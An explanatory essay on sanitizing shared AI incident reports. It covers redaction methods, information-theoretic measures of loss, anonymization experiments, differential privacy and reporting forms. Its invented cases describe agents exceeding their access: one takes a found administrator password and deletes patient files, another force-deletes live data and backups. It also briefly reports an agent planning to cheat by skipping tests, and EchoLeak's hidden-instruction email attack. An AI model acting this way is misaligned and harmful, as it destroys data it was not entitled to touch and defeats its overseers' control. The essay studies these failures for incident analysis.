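# How much useful signal survives sanitization in shared AI incident reports

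## What an incident report contains and why it is sanitized

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator authorized. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives a typical case: an American eating-disorder charity took down its chatbot after it reportedly gave diet advice that could hurt people who came for help. It is also an incident when a company's AI system logs in to a server that nobody gave it access to, even if nothing breaks. The organization's own engineers and managers are the first to read the incident report. Some organizations also share a version with a government agency, the public, or others who run similar systems and could use it to avoid the same failure. Organizations usually sanitize a report before sharing it, which means they remove, blur, paraphrase or pool details. De-identification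 is the kind of sanitization that aims to hide who reported the incident or who was involved.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether the event must have caused harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body, reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for those that plausibly could have. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog built mostly from press reports, count some harmless events as incidents, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but didn't, because someone stopped it or it happened to do no harm. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic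 Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable to other organizations because an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. A report on an agent is based on its trace, the step-by-step record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Investigators search the trace for indicators, specific observable signs of an attack or failure, such as a network address, a file's digital fingerprint or a string of text in a prompt. An indicator is hard to use without context: what investigators saw it doing, when, against whom, and how sure they are.

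Here is an invented example. A clinic's engineers might write, for internal use:

> At 02:14 on 9 March 2026 the records agent at Harrow Lane Clinics (vendor model, version 4.1, with a database tool and access to the shared drive) hit a permission error while merging duplicate patient files. It searched the drive, found an administrator password in migrate_old.txt, logged in with it and deleted 1,140 files. One belonged to J. Okafor, whose operation we postponed. The agent's instructions included the line "Finish every merge by 6 a.m. and leave no errors open." Our monitoring covers the agent's messages to staff but not its database commands, so no alarm went off. Dana Reiss restored the files from backup at 07:30.

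And the version that the clinic shares, once its lawyers and its privacy officer have finished:

> In early 2026 an AI agent at a healthcare provider exceeded its permissions during a routine data task and deleted some records. Staff restored the records from backup. The provider has since strengthened its access controls.

The short version can be accurate and still leave out that the agent searched for a password after it met an error, that its instructions pushed it to clear errors, and that nobody was watching its database commands.

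### Four reasons for removing details

The two names were removed for privacy. Privacy redaction generally covers names, email addresses, account identifiers and the free text in which they appear. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard American advice. It tells organizations to redact personal information that has no bearing on the threat, and notes that many indicators, such as file fingerprints and port numbers, contain almost no personal information. Cyber defenders therefore need not lose much useful information to privacy redaction. The loss is probably greater with AI incidents, because much of a trace is ordinary language, such as what a user typed or what a document said, and personal details can appear in the same sentences as the explanation.

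Liability and reputation are the reasons for removing the clinic's name, the exact date, the number of files, the postponed operation and the admission about monitoring. A patient's lawyer would want all of these, and Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, in slides for a NIST workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), says this second use of safety data makes accidents politically hard to share. Johnson and colleagues accept legal limits on sharing where the concern is real, but warn that arbitrary limits delay the information, reduce how much is shared and make it less useful. They add that an organization may share more when nobody can trace the report to it, but that recipients trust an unknown source less and cannot tell whether two matching reports come from two witnesses or one.

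Reports are also sanitized to protect trade secrets. The details removed are the model and its version, the instructions, the tools and how the clinic or its vendor has connected them. Disclosing these can help a competitor or breach a confidentiality agreement, so the clinic may not be free to share them even if it wants to. Dixon and Frase propose that AI systems carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would save a snapshot of a model's technical data during an incident, and they expect companies to object on trade-secret grounds.

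A sanitized report omits the file name, the gap in monitoring and, in other cases, any prompt that reliably triggers the failure, because these details could help attackers. Johnson and colleagues note that shared logs can expose how an organization detects intruders, and that attackers then change their methods or pick another target. The risk depends on what attackers already know. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the security profession's rule of thumb, which is to publicize weaknesses that attackers widely know and withhold those that few of them know until the owners of the affected systems can fix them. At the clinic, this reason for withholding details could disappear within days, once someone deletes the password file and extends the monitoring.

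There can be several reasons to remove the same detail. The instruction about finishing by 6 a.m. is part of the clinic's or the vendor's private setup, would look bad in court, and could lead an attacker to infer that error messages put the agent under pressure. It may also be the main cause of the accident. If a law dealt with the liability, privacy and security would still be reasons to cut the instruction.

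### Who reads the report, and for what

A security analyst at another hospital who wants to know whether the same thing has happened there needs something to search her logs for, such as an agent's account opening a file that contains a password, followed within minutes by an administrator login from the same machine. The clinic's shared version contains nothing she could search for. She also needs context, so Johnson and colleagues ask those who share an indicator to attach notes on how to interpret it, what to use it for and how it relates to other indicators.

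An engineer who runs a similar agent instead needs to find out whether her system would fail in the same way, and to change it if so. She would like steps to reproduce the failure or, failing that, the model version, the instructions, the tools, the permissions and the error that came just before it. These details matter because the behavior of AI systems is "tightly bound to deployment context, data, and model components" (Turri, 2026, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*). The same model with other instructions might have stopped at the error and asked for help. She has no use for the patient's name, the clinic's name or the date, but removing trade secrets would take out nearly everything she needs.

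A regulator who counts events needs much less detail, as long as everyone supplies the same details. Dixon and Frase describe how American states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it difficult to assemble a national dataset. The regulator also has to tell one event from another. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of autonomous-vehicle accidents often lack any distinguishing technical detail, so investigators end up treating many crashes as one group.

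The OECD framework is a form for policymakers, and it requires little of what an engineer would need. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the name and version of the system, the organization that built or deployed it and the steps to reproduce the incident are all optional. With a named submitter and an attachment, the clinic's three-sentence version could fill every mandatory field, so a complete form doesn't show that an engineer could act on the report. This design is reasonable for a system that has to accept reports from anyone, including people who know few technical facts, and Perset and colleagues let others make more fields mandatory.

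Researchers looking for causes are the hardest readers to satisfy. Turri lists data updates, retraining and responses to earlier incidents among the points at which things can go wrong, and notes that observable behavior is often a poor guide to what produced it. The clinic's agent may have taken the password because of the deadline, the wording of the error message, or a recent update that had made the model more persistent. To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs the whole trace and some history, including details that looked irrelevant to whoever wrote the report. Nobody knows the cause early in an investigation, so nobody can be sure of cutting only what doesn't matter.

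### How cyber threat sharing is organized

Organizations that defend computer networks have faced this trade-off for much longer. They do much of their sharing through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which are membership bodies, usually one per industry, that circulate reports among their members. Finance and healthcare each have one, and McGregor counts about 19 in his survey of bodies that hold data relevant to AI incidents. The aim, in a slogan that Johnson and colleagues borrow, is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". The reasoning is that companies in one industry tend to face the same attackers, who use the same methods against the same kinds of system.

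Some of what members share is prose, often describing tactics, techniques and procedures, which are how an attacker works rather than the traces a particular attack leaves. Other material is written for software to read. STIX is a common format for describing indicators this way, and a companion protocol, TAXII, carries them between organizations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a machine-readable feed, Automated Indicator Sharing, which it describes as using STIX (CISA, 2022). A recipient's security tools can then act on a new address before anyone reads a report, but only if the sender has put the useful facts into fields that software can process.

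Senders also mark what they share with a color to limit how widely recipients may share it. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the current standard from FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, defines the labels as follows.

| Label | Who else may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
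| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

According to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the management of a sharing center may pass a company's AMBER report to the center's members, but an ordinary member may not. If the report is marked AMBER+STRICT, management must ask the sender first. A government agency or corporate group that holds an AMBER+STRICT report may still use what it has learned to protect outside organizations or subsidiaries, as long as it does not hand over the report. These rules are not legally binding and depend on trust among people who expect to deal with each other again.

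The labels offer an alternative to sanitization. A sender can remove details and share the report with anyone, or keep the details and restrict who can read it. Most arrangements combine the two. The Chatham House Rule, which FIRST mentions as a possible companion to its labels, lets people who attend a meeting use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

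Paeth and colleagues call cybersecurity perhaps the most relevant field with established reporting practices, since both fields deal with widely used software and with harms that range from car crashes to leaked data. Cybersecurity's traffic-light labels had been in use for nearly two decades by 2022, while most of AI's own sharing bodies are still only planned. The US government called for an AI sharing center in July 2025, and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that it was still in "ongoing policy dialogue" in February 2026. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organizations proposed another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Linux Foundation wrote in its announcement that no broadly adopted framework existed for sharing AI operational failures in confidence.

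Many AI failures, though, have no attacker. McGregor sorts incidents into security incidents, in which the AI system is the target; misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm; and accidents. He also counts misuse as a security incident when a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request, but accidents remain a separate category. *When it comes to AI incidents* includes the example of a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a license plate, after which officials fined a stranger.

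Sanitization affects a report differently when the incident had no attacker. For network data, Johnson and colleagues can offer a fairly simple rule: share the attacker's addresses and mask the victim's. This works because the details other defenders need are mostly not the ones the victim wants to hide. In the clinic's accident, every detail in the full report belongs to the clinic, its patient or its vendor, so removing those details leaves no hostile server to share. The indicators would also be of little use elsewhere, since attackers reuse their tools on many victims but no other clinic is likely to have a file called migrate_old.txt. Krell makes a similar point about agent failures, which he says often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". A description of the behavior could be useful to others: an agent that meets a permission error may go looking for someone else's password.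 The shared version left that description out, even though it identifies nobody.

People who handle safety reports and people who handle security reports also need different facts. *When it comes to AI incidents* describes a hypothetical camera system that fails to recognize people with certain facial features as human. A safety report would need to record who is harmed and how badly. If burglars learn to alter their faces so that the same cameras, guarding a house, miss them, the security team needs to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it, how common the camera is and whether other products share its parts. The OECD's fields do not cover these facts. But asking for full attack documentation in every human rights case would bury the facts that matter there.

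An AI incident can be both an intrusion and an accident. Muncaster notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real targets during testing in 2026. For the target's staff, such an event is an intrusion, with logins and addresses to search for, while for the developer it is an accident. The same sanitized report could serve the staff well and be of almost no use to the developer.

How much of a report's useful signal survives sanitization depends on the recipient and the task. Useful signal is information that changes what a recipient can detect, fix or decide. The clinic's three sentences contain some for a regulator and almost none for an engineer. Any claim that a sanitized report is still useful, or has become useless, must therefore specify both the recipient and the task.

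## How sanitization works and how its losses are measured

Organizations commonly sanitize a report by deleting details, replacing them with more general ones, swapping names for pseudonyms, paraphrasing the text, pooling many reports into totals, or delaying its release. What readers can still work out depends a good deal on the method.

### Six ways to sanitize a report

Deleting a detail hides it completely, unless it also appears elsewhere in the report. Deletion also removes every link that depended on the detail. Suppose the invented clinic's log shows the account ops-admin-3 logging in at 02:16 and deleting patient files at 02:19. If the clinic deletes the account names, an analyst at another hospital can see a login and file deletions, but can't tell whether the same account did both.

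Consistent pseudonyms keep that link. If ops-admin-3 becomes "account B" everywhere, the analyst can follow account B from the login to the deletions and see that it had never been active at night before. She can no longer match the account with anything outside the report, such as her own logs. The surviving links can also reveal identities, because a computer's pattern of activity can identify it under any name. Coull, Wright and colleagues (2007), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, identified computers in anonymized network records using only public information.

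Generalization replaces a value with a broader one, so that "9 March 2026" becomes "early 2026" and "version 4.1" becomes "a vendor model". This enlarges the anonymity set, the group of organizations that the report could equally well describe. It also rules out any comparison finer than the new category, so an engineer who still runs version 4.0 can't tell whether the failure began with 4.1. How well generalization hides the clinic depends on who else fits the description, since "a healthcare provider" covers thousands of organizations in a large country and perhaps three on a small island. For the same reason, Plonka and Berger (2017) argue in *kIP* that cutting internet addresses to a fixed length guarantees no particular level of privacy.

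Paraphrasing removes distinctive wording, such as a vendor's private instructions, and whatever else the writer thinks unimportant. Its losses are the hardest to predict because no rule determines what the writer will leave out. Readers can't see from a paraphrase that something is missing, as they can from a black bar. A paraphrase can also mislead them. The clinic wrote that its agent "exceeded its permissions", which could mean that the agent's own account had too much access. The agent had actually logged in with somebody else's password, which requires a different fix.

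Aggregation turns the clinic's accident into one of, say, 14 cases of unauthorized access by AI agents that healthcare providers reported in a quarter. A reader can learn how common such cases are and whether they are increasing, but not the order of events in any one case. Aggregation also hides which features occurred together, unless somebody tabulates them jointly. If 14 of 40 incidents involved unauthorized access and 14 involved a deadline in the agent's instructions, the two groups could be the same 14 incidents or could have none in common.

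Delaying a report gives the clinic time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. The text is unchanged, so readers can still draw every inference about the cause. But other clinics can't act on the report until it comes out, and by then some details may no longer apply to their systems.

### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers a way to measure what these operations take out. Call the cause of the incident C, the full report X and the sanitized report R. A reader's uncertainty about the cause before reading anything is its entropy, H(C), where p is the probability of each possible cause:

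> H(C) = −Σ p log₂ p

The unit is the bit. Roughly, the entropy is the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that the reader would need to ask, on average, to find the cause. Reading the sanitized report reduces this to H(C | R), the average uncertainty that remains. The difference is the mutual information between the report and the cause:

> I(C; R) = H(C) − H(C | R)

The loss from sanitization is I(C; X) − I(C; R), the information about the cause in the full report minus the information about the cause in the sanitized one.

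Suppose that investigators at the clinic can think of four reasons why the agent took the password, and consider them equally likely.

| Possible cause | Present since | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to leave no errors open by 6 a.m. | Last week | Rewrite the instructions |
| An instruction that lets the agent use any login it finds | Installation | Rewrite the instructions |
| An update that made the model more persistent | Last week | Undo the update |
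| An error message that suggests trying another account | Installation | Reword the message |

Four equally likely causes amount to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If the full report identifies the cause, it carries 2 bits. A sanitized report that attributes the incident to "the agent's instructions" leaves two possible causes, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the report has kept 1 bit. A report that contains only the category "unauthorized access" fits all four causes, so it keeps no information about which one was responsible. It is still true, and a regulator who counts such events can use it.

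A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what a recipient can do about the loss. Let Z be anything she produces from the sanitized report alone, such as a summary, a statistical analysis or a reconstruction by a language model. Then:

> I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; R)

Because Z comes only from R, it adds no information about the cause once the reader has R, so R and Z together carry exactly I(C; R). Z alone can't carry more than R and Z together, so it carries at most I(C; R).

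A language model may contain a lot of information about how agents fail, and its guess that a deadline was to blame may be correct. But that information would be the same whatever had happened at the clinic, so it belongs in the probabilities the reader starts with. To learn more about this accident, the reader needs more evidence from it, such as a second witness or an answer from the clinic's engineers. This is a good reason for the clinic to keep its original report, because only the clinic can restore a removed detail later.

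The measure is hard to apply in practice because investigators seldom have a complete list of causes, let alone their probabilities. In place of the cause, the experiments described below use something researchers can count, such as the attacks a detector finds.

### Why bits are not value

The number of bits in a report doesn't determine its value. Suppose an engineer at another clinic that runs the same agent has time for only one repair before tonight's run. Without a report, her best choice is to rewrite the instructions, which is the right repair for two of the four causes and so works half the time.

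A report that reveals only whether the instructions caused the incident gives her 1 bit of information. If they did, she rewrites them and is certain to succeed, although she doesn't know which instruction was at fault. If they didn't, she has to choose between the update and the error message, and succeeds half the time. Her overall chance of success rises to 75%.

Suppose instead that the report reveals only whether the cause was a recent change, which is also 1 bit. A recent change could be the deadline or the update, and an old cause could be the permissive instruction or the error message. The two causes in each pair need different repairs, so she chooses correctly half the time, as she would have without the report. The bit doesn't help her, though it might be very useful to a vendor deciding whether to test its updates for longer.

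The deadline and the permissive instruction call for the same repair, so she doesn't need to tell them apart. A report that gives only the repair carries 1.5 bits instead of the full 2, and she still succeeds every time. The clinic could therefore blur the embarrassing detail, that it had told its agent to leave no errors open, without making the report less useful to her. But a researcher studying how deadlines affect AI agents would lose the detail they wanted.

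### Experiments on network logs

Network security researchers have measured such losses by running the same analysis on a log before and after anonymizing it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, Lakkaraju and Slagell (2007) did this with a day of traffic from a simulated network that its builders attacked in 1999. Snort, a program that checks traffic against a list of rules, raised 81 alerts of 19 types on the original log. The researchers then made 152 versions of the log, each with one field altered, such as the sender's address or the time, and ran Snort on each version. They treated the original 81 alerts as correct.

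| Change to the log | Alerts | Types of alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 19 |
| Shift the times by a random amount | 81 | 19 |
| Delete the senders' addresses | 9 | 4 |
| Replace senders' addresses with random pseudonyms | 9 | 4 |
| Replace them with pseudonyms that keep neighboring addresses together | 1,014 | 5 |
| Replace destination ports with other port numbers at random | 18 | 2 |
| Set every destination port to 0 | 923,033 | 2 |

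A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular service on a computer. The two port rows concern TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic. Port 0 is suspicious in itself, so when the researchers wrote 0 into the field, Snort raised an alert for nearly every packet. The change destroyed real information and added a false pattern. A recipient who didn't know about the zeros could spend a long time investigating an attack that never happened. If she did know, she could switch off the rule that flags port 0, but she still couldn't recover the lost alerts.

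The choice of field mattered more than the choice of method. Most fields could be deleted without losing any alerts. Changing either address field, by any method, lost an average of 72 of the 81 alerts, and changing the TCP ports lost more than 75. Pseudonyms did no better than deletion, probably because Snort mostly matches particular values and makes little use of the links that pseudonyms preserve. Pseudonyms would have been far more useful to an investigator tracing one computer through the log.

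The effects of several changes also did not simply add together. Three alterations that separately produced 1,014, 7 and 399 false alerts produced 1,010 when the researchers combined them. It is therefore risky to approve redactions one by one and assume that the total damage will be the sum of their individual effects. The experiment was limited to an artificial network and one detector, and Lakkaraju and Slagell suspect that a different set of rules would change the results.

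In *The Risk-Utility Tradeoff for IP Address Truncation*, Burkhart, Brauckhoff and colleagues (2009) tested what happens when an operator cuts the last digits off every address in its traffic records. They used three weeks of real traffic from the Swiss academic network, some 43 billion connections. Each address had 32 binary digits, and cutting off the last eight merges up to 256 neighboring addresses into one. The researchers labeled 15-minute intervals by hand, and used 1,305 normal ones and 571 that contained a scan or an attempt to overload a server. They then measured how well an automatic detector could separate the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

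The answer depended on what the detector measured. When it counted distinct addresses, cutting only four digits made it practically useless. With false alarms held at 5%, it caught fewer than half as many attacks as before. When it measured how evenly traffic was spread over the same shortened addresses, it still scored 0.94 after a cut of eight digits from the addresses inside the network. An analyst who had tried only the count would have wrongly concluded that truncation had ruined the data. A single analysis, whether it fails or succeeds, is therefore weak evidence of whether a sanitized report is still useful.

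Burkhart and colleagues also used entropy to measure privacy, as uncertainty about a computer's identity rather than an incident's cause. If three active addresses share the same shortened form, someone trying to identify one of them faces log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of uncertainty. If only one active address has that form, there is no uncertainty, however much of the address the operator has cut. Combining this measure with the detection scores gave the following trade-offs.

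| Addresses | Digits cut | Detection score | Chance of guessing the original address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the network | 8 | 0.94 | 3.5% |
| Inside the network | 12 | 0.87 | 0.2% |
| Outside the network | 16 | 0.97 | 2.0% |

These trade-offs are favorable, but the chances of identification hold only if nobody knows anything more about the computers. If two addresses share a shortened form, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one was recorded. That falls to 0.44 bits for someone who knows that one of them handles ten times as much traffic as the other.

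*The Devil and Packet Trace Anonymization* (2006) is an unusually careful account of how Pang, Allman and colleagues prepared traffic records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for public release. They removed the content of every message and wrote a separate rule for each remaining field. One field held readings from each computer's internal clock. Researchers need these readings to work out the order of events, but tiny errors in a clock can identify the machine. The group replaced the readings with a counter, which preserves the order but removes the timing.

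To measure what sanitization had removed, the researchers ran two analyses on the records before and after it. The first, which counted the data sent in each connection, gave identical results apart from the addresses. The second, which guesses each computer's operating system, still worked, except that it could no longer estimate how long a machine had been running. The researchers acknowledged bigger losses for other uses. The sanitized records would be useless for developing a detector that reads the content of messages. Sanitization also gave computers that someone had scanned for weaknesses a different pseudonym in the scanning traffic, so nobody could reassemble everything that such a computer had done.

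Pang and colleagues published the records with notes that listed, among other things, how many packets they had removed, which packets had arrived damaged and which addresses belonged to scanners. These notes come close to the redaction statement an AI incident report would need, a published note on what was removed and whether it mattered to the conclusions. Such a note would have prevented most of the confusion over port 0 among Snort's users.

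A network packet has a fixed set of fields, so its owner can write and test a sanitization rule for each one. An AI agent's trace can contain a private detail and the cause of the incident in the same sentence, and no field-by-field rule can separate them.

### Totals and differential privacy

When texts are too revealing to publish, an organization can publish aggregate statistics about them instead, usually with a minimum group size as a safeguard. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models, has a model summarize each conversation, groups similar summaries and describes each group. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts; the account minimum prevents one heavy user from making up a whole group (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

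The minimum varies between releases. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) mentions 50 conversations as an example, and shows that layered safeguards of this type can still leak private details. The documentation for Anthropic's economic statistics, as copied on the data site Baselight, gives minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state. An incident affecting only one organization would fall below all of these minimums.

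Differential privacy replaces the minimum with a mathematical guarantee. The publisher adds random noise, and chooses the amount so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Let D and D′ be two collections of reports that differ in a single report, M the procedure that turns a collection into a published result, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

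> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including the clinic's report in the collection can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely.

To publish a count with this guarantee, the organization would typically add noise that shifts it up or down by about 10. If 400 reports describe agents that used other people's passwords, the published figure might be 391 or 412, and the year-to-year trend would still be visible. If only the clinic reported such a case, the figure might be −6 or 13, and a reader would learn practically nothing from it. By the earlier measure, the published count can carry at most about 0.14 bits about any one report to a reader who already knows all the others, while naming the clinic's cause takes 2 bits.

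The method works well for trends but hides single events by design. A new type of AI failure begins as a single event, so these statistics don't show it at first. The privacy guarantee has to apply to whatever unit needs protection. If it covers single reports, an organization that files 50 of them gets much weaker protection, and protecting the whole organization requires more noise.

Tamkin and colleagues judged differential privacy difficult to apply to Clio because its output is rich text rather than numbers. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building summaries from keywords that a differentially private procedure has selected. Google applied the method to requests for AI-generated images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). The paper describes the privacy guarantee as "mathematical,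 not heuristic" because it holds even if a model fails to redact a name.

*SHIP* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly publish each attribute separately, with its own noisy totals. For incident reports, that would lose detail and bring back the problem of the two groups of 14, because readers would learn how many agents had deadlines and how many took passwords, but not whether they were the same agents.

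### What AI-written summaries keep

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee and relies on several layers of paraphrase and filtering. Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers by having a model check 5,000 conversations for information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organization. The model found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions.

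To measure what survived, Tamkin and colleagues also generated about 19,500 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 84% for a similar set about harmful topics. They attributed part of the gap to poorer test data and overlapping categories. People also checked the group titles by hand and found that 99% were accurate for ordinary conversations and 96% for conversations that safety tools had flagged. The inaccurate titles in the flagged groups were usually too general about the type of harm.

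A sanitized report can score high on this test even if it has completely lost the cause of the incident. The clinic's three-sentence report would pass, since any reader could assign it to "AI agents exceeding their permissions". Questions about what a model did wrong are harder than questions about topic, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures don't cover these harder questions. The appendix accompanies a pilot in which three outside research groups each used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations.

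The appendix lists several ways the summaries can mislead. A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, unless it can also answer that nothing was notable. Descriptions tend to be exaggerated, as when ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". About 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics but receive a single description, and groups too small to publish may be merged with unrelated ones. Anthropic therefore advises against using the group descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. Paraphrase by a model can evidently make a report more alarming as well as remove facts from it.

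Readers of the summaries can't easily detect any of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the outside researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of conversations, where they could compare the summaries with the originals. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the private data, and nobody could check the categories against those originals. An organization that shares sanitized incident reports could reduce this problem by having someone with access to the originals test a sample.

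Privacy reviewers at Imperial College London could not identify any user from the pilot's results, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description echoed the project's wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and make the descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Both changes would improve privacy but make it harder for the maintainers of such a project to recognize their software in a report of a problem.

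Before releasing the results, Anthropic also removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, and gave the researchers a brief reason each time. This is a small loss for people who study everyday uses of AI. But the material on misuse that Anthropic cut described how users had got around its safeguards, and a security team at another AI company would probably have wanted those groups more than all the rest.

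## Which details of an AI failure carry the lesson and which reveal the developer

Some parts of an incident report explain the failure without showing whose it was, and others identify the company and explain very little. An invented case shows what a full report can contain. Bellmoor is one of a handful of companies that train frontier models, the most capable ones, and its engineers write for internal use:

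> At 16:20 on 14 April 2026 our coding agent, running on Lark 4.2 (released 9 April), was working for Quillmere Freight. The user had typed: "The test server is out of disk space. Clear it up." Our system prompt reads: "Resolve blockers yourself. Ask the user only if you cannot proceed." The agent had a command line and the storage tool stowctl 5.1, and its account could delete both test and live volumes. It listed the volumes, but our software shows it only the first 50 lines of any output, and the label marking qf-ship-tmp as live was on line 63. The agent tried to delete that volume and got the error "volume in use". Its reasoning reads: "The name ends in tmp, so this is probably test data. Force will clear the lock." It repeated the command with the force option, which in stowctl 5.1 also deletes the backups. A monitor flagged this at 16:21 and sent an alert to a queue that nobody reads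 until morning. Quillmere lost 11 days of shipping records. The agent now has a test-only account and needs a person's approval to force a deletion.

A volume is a section of storage. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before anything the user types.

### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the software that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term doesn't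 imply a humanlike mind.

Bellmoor's report describes causes in every category, and each suggests a different fix. The 50-line limit and the instruction to avoid questions are system factors, the vague request and the powerful account are contextual factors, and the guess based on a file name is a cognitive error.

Ezell and colleagues also list which records can reveal which causes. The user's request and the details of the tools can reveal contextual factors, and a log of changes to the system can reveal system factors. The trace, which contains the agent's reasoning text and timestamped actions, can point to any kind of cause. A company that removes the trace therefore hides more possible causes than one that removes the names of the tools. For example, no outsider would learn that the agent never saw line 63 without the trace.

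A model's written reasoning can answer questions that its actions leave open. During one test, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the model's actions, so an investigator should treat it as a lead.

A report can name the developer without explaining why the failure happened. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The public advisories on this flaw, called EchoLeak, named the product and described what happened. Ezell and colleagues still couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognized them as foreign and obeyed anyway. They and other developers would have needed the logs, the reasoning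 text and the documentation of Microsoft's repair to learn why Copilot complied.

### What reporting forms ask for

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact version of the model and system, the tools and their versions, and a redacted log. The developer would keep the full log and the history of changes for investigators who ask. This division protects users' private data but is not designed to hide the developer.

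Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice in *FLARE-AI*, which presents an online form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. The form has six core fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. It can show up to 30 fields, depending on the answers. Contact details are optional, so a reporter can stay anonymous while naming the developer. The OECD form instead requires information about the submitter but not the developer's name.

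Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, such as a website or another company's product. Most of the 12 existing forms in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. The OECD form has optional fields for the system's task and degree of autonomy, but none dedicated to prompts, traces or tool permissions. Perset and colleagues suggest separate guidelines for collecting information on causes from people with privileged access.

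One optional FLARE-AI field, the session identifier, largely avoids the trade-off between detail and secrecy. It lets the developer find the conversation in its own logs but gives other readers almost no information. It works only while the log exists. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. FLARE-AI's reach was also small at its launch in July 2026, when the demo delivered reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

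### What each field offers and gives away

The table below rates how strongly each field identifies the developer on its own. The ratings are judgments, not measurements. The last column replaces each detail with a functional description, an account of what something did or could do that doesn't name or quote it.

| Field | What a recipient can do with it | How strongly it identifies the developer | Functional description in Bellmoor's case |
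|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Check whether it uses the same model; rerun the failure | Completely | A frontier model, updated days earlier |
| System prompt | Look for similar instructions in its own prompt | Strongly if quoted | Told to ask questions only as a last resort |
| Task prompt | Build a test; judge whether the request was clear | Weakly, but it may reveal the customer | A vague request to free space on a test server |
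| Tools and permissions | Compare them with its own agent's access | Strongly for in-house tools, weakly for common ones | An account that could delete test and live data |
| Trace | Find the step at which a safeguard would have helped | Strongly if long and unedited | Shortened list, failed deletion, forced deletion |
| Reasoning text | Choose between explanations | Strongly if quoted at length | Inferred from a name that the data was disposable |
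| Monitoring alerts | Check whether its own monitor would catch this, and who would respond | Weakly, but attackers learn what goes unwatched | Alert within a minute, nobody on duty |
| Date | Match the failure to an update; see whether the report is still current | Weakly, unless something public happened then | Five days after a model update |
| Harm | Decide how urgent the problem is; count similar cases | Weakly, unless the victim has complained in public | Permanent loss of a customer's live data |
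| Fix | Copy it, or notice what it leaves out | Weakly, unless the release notes mention it | Test-only account; approval for forced deletions |

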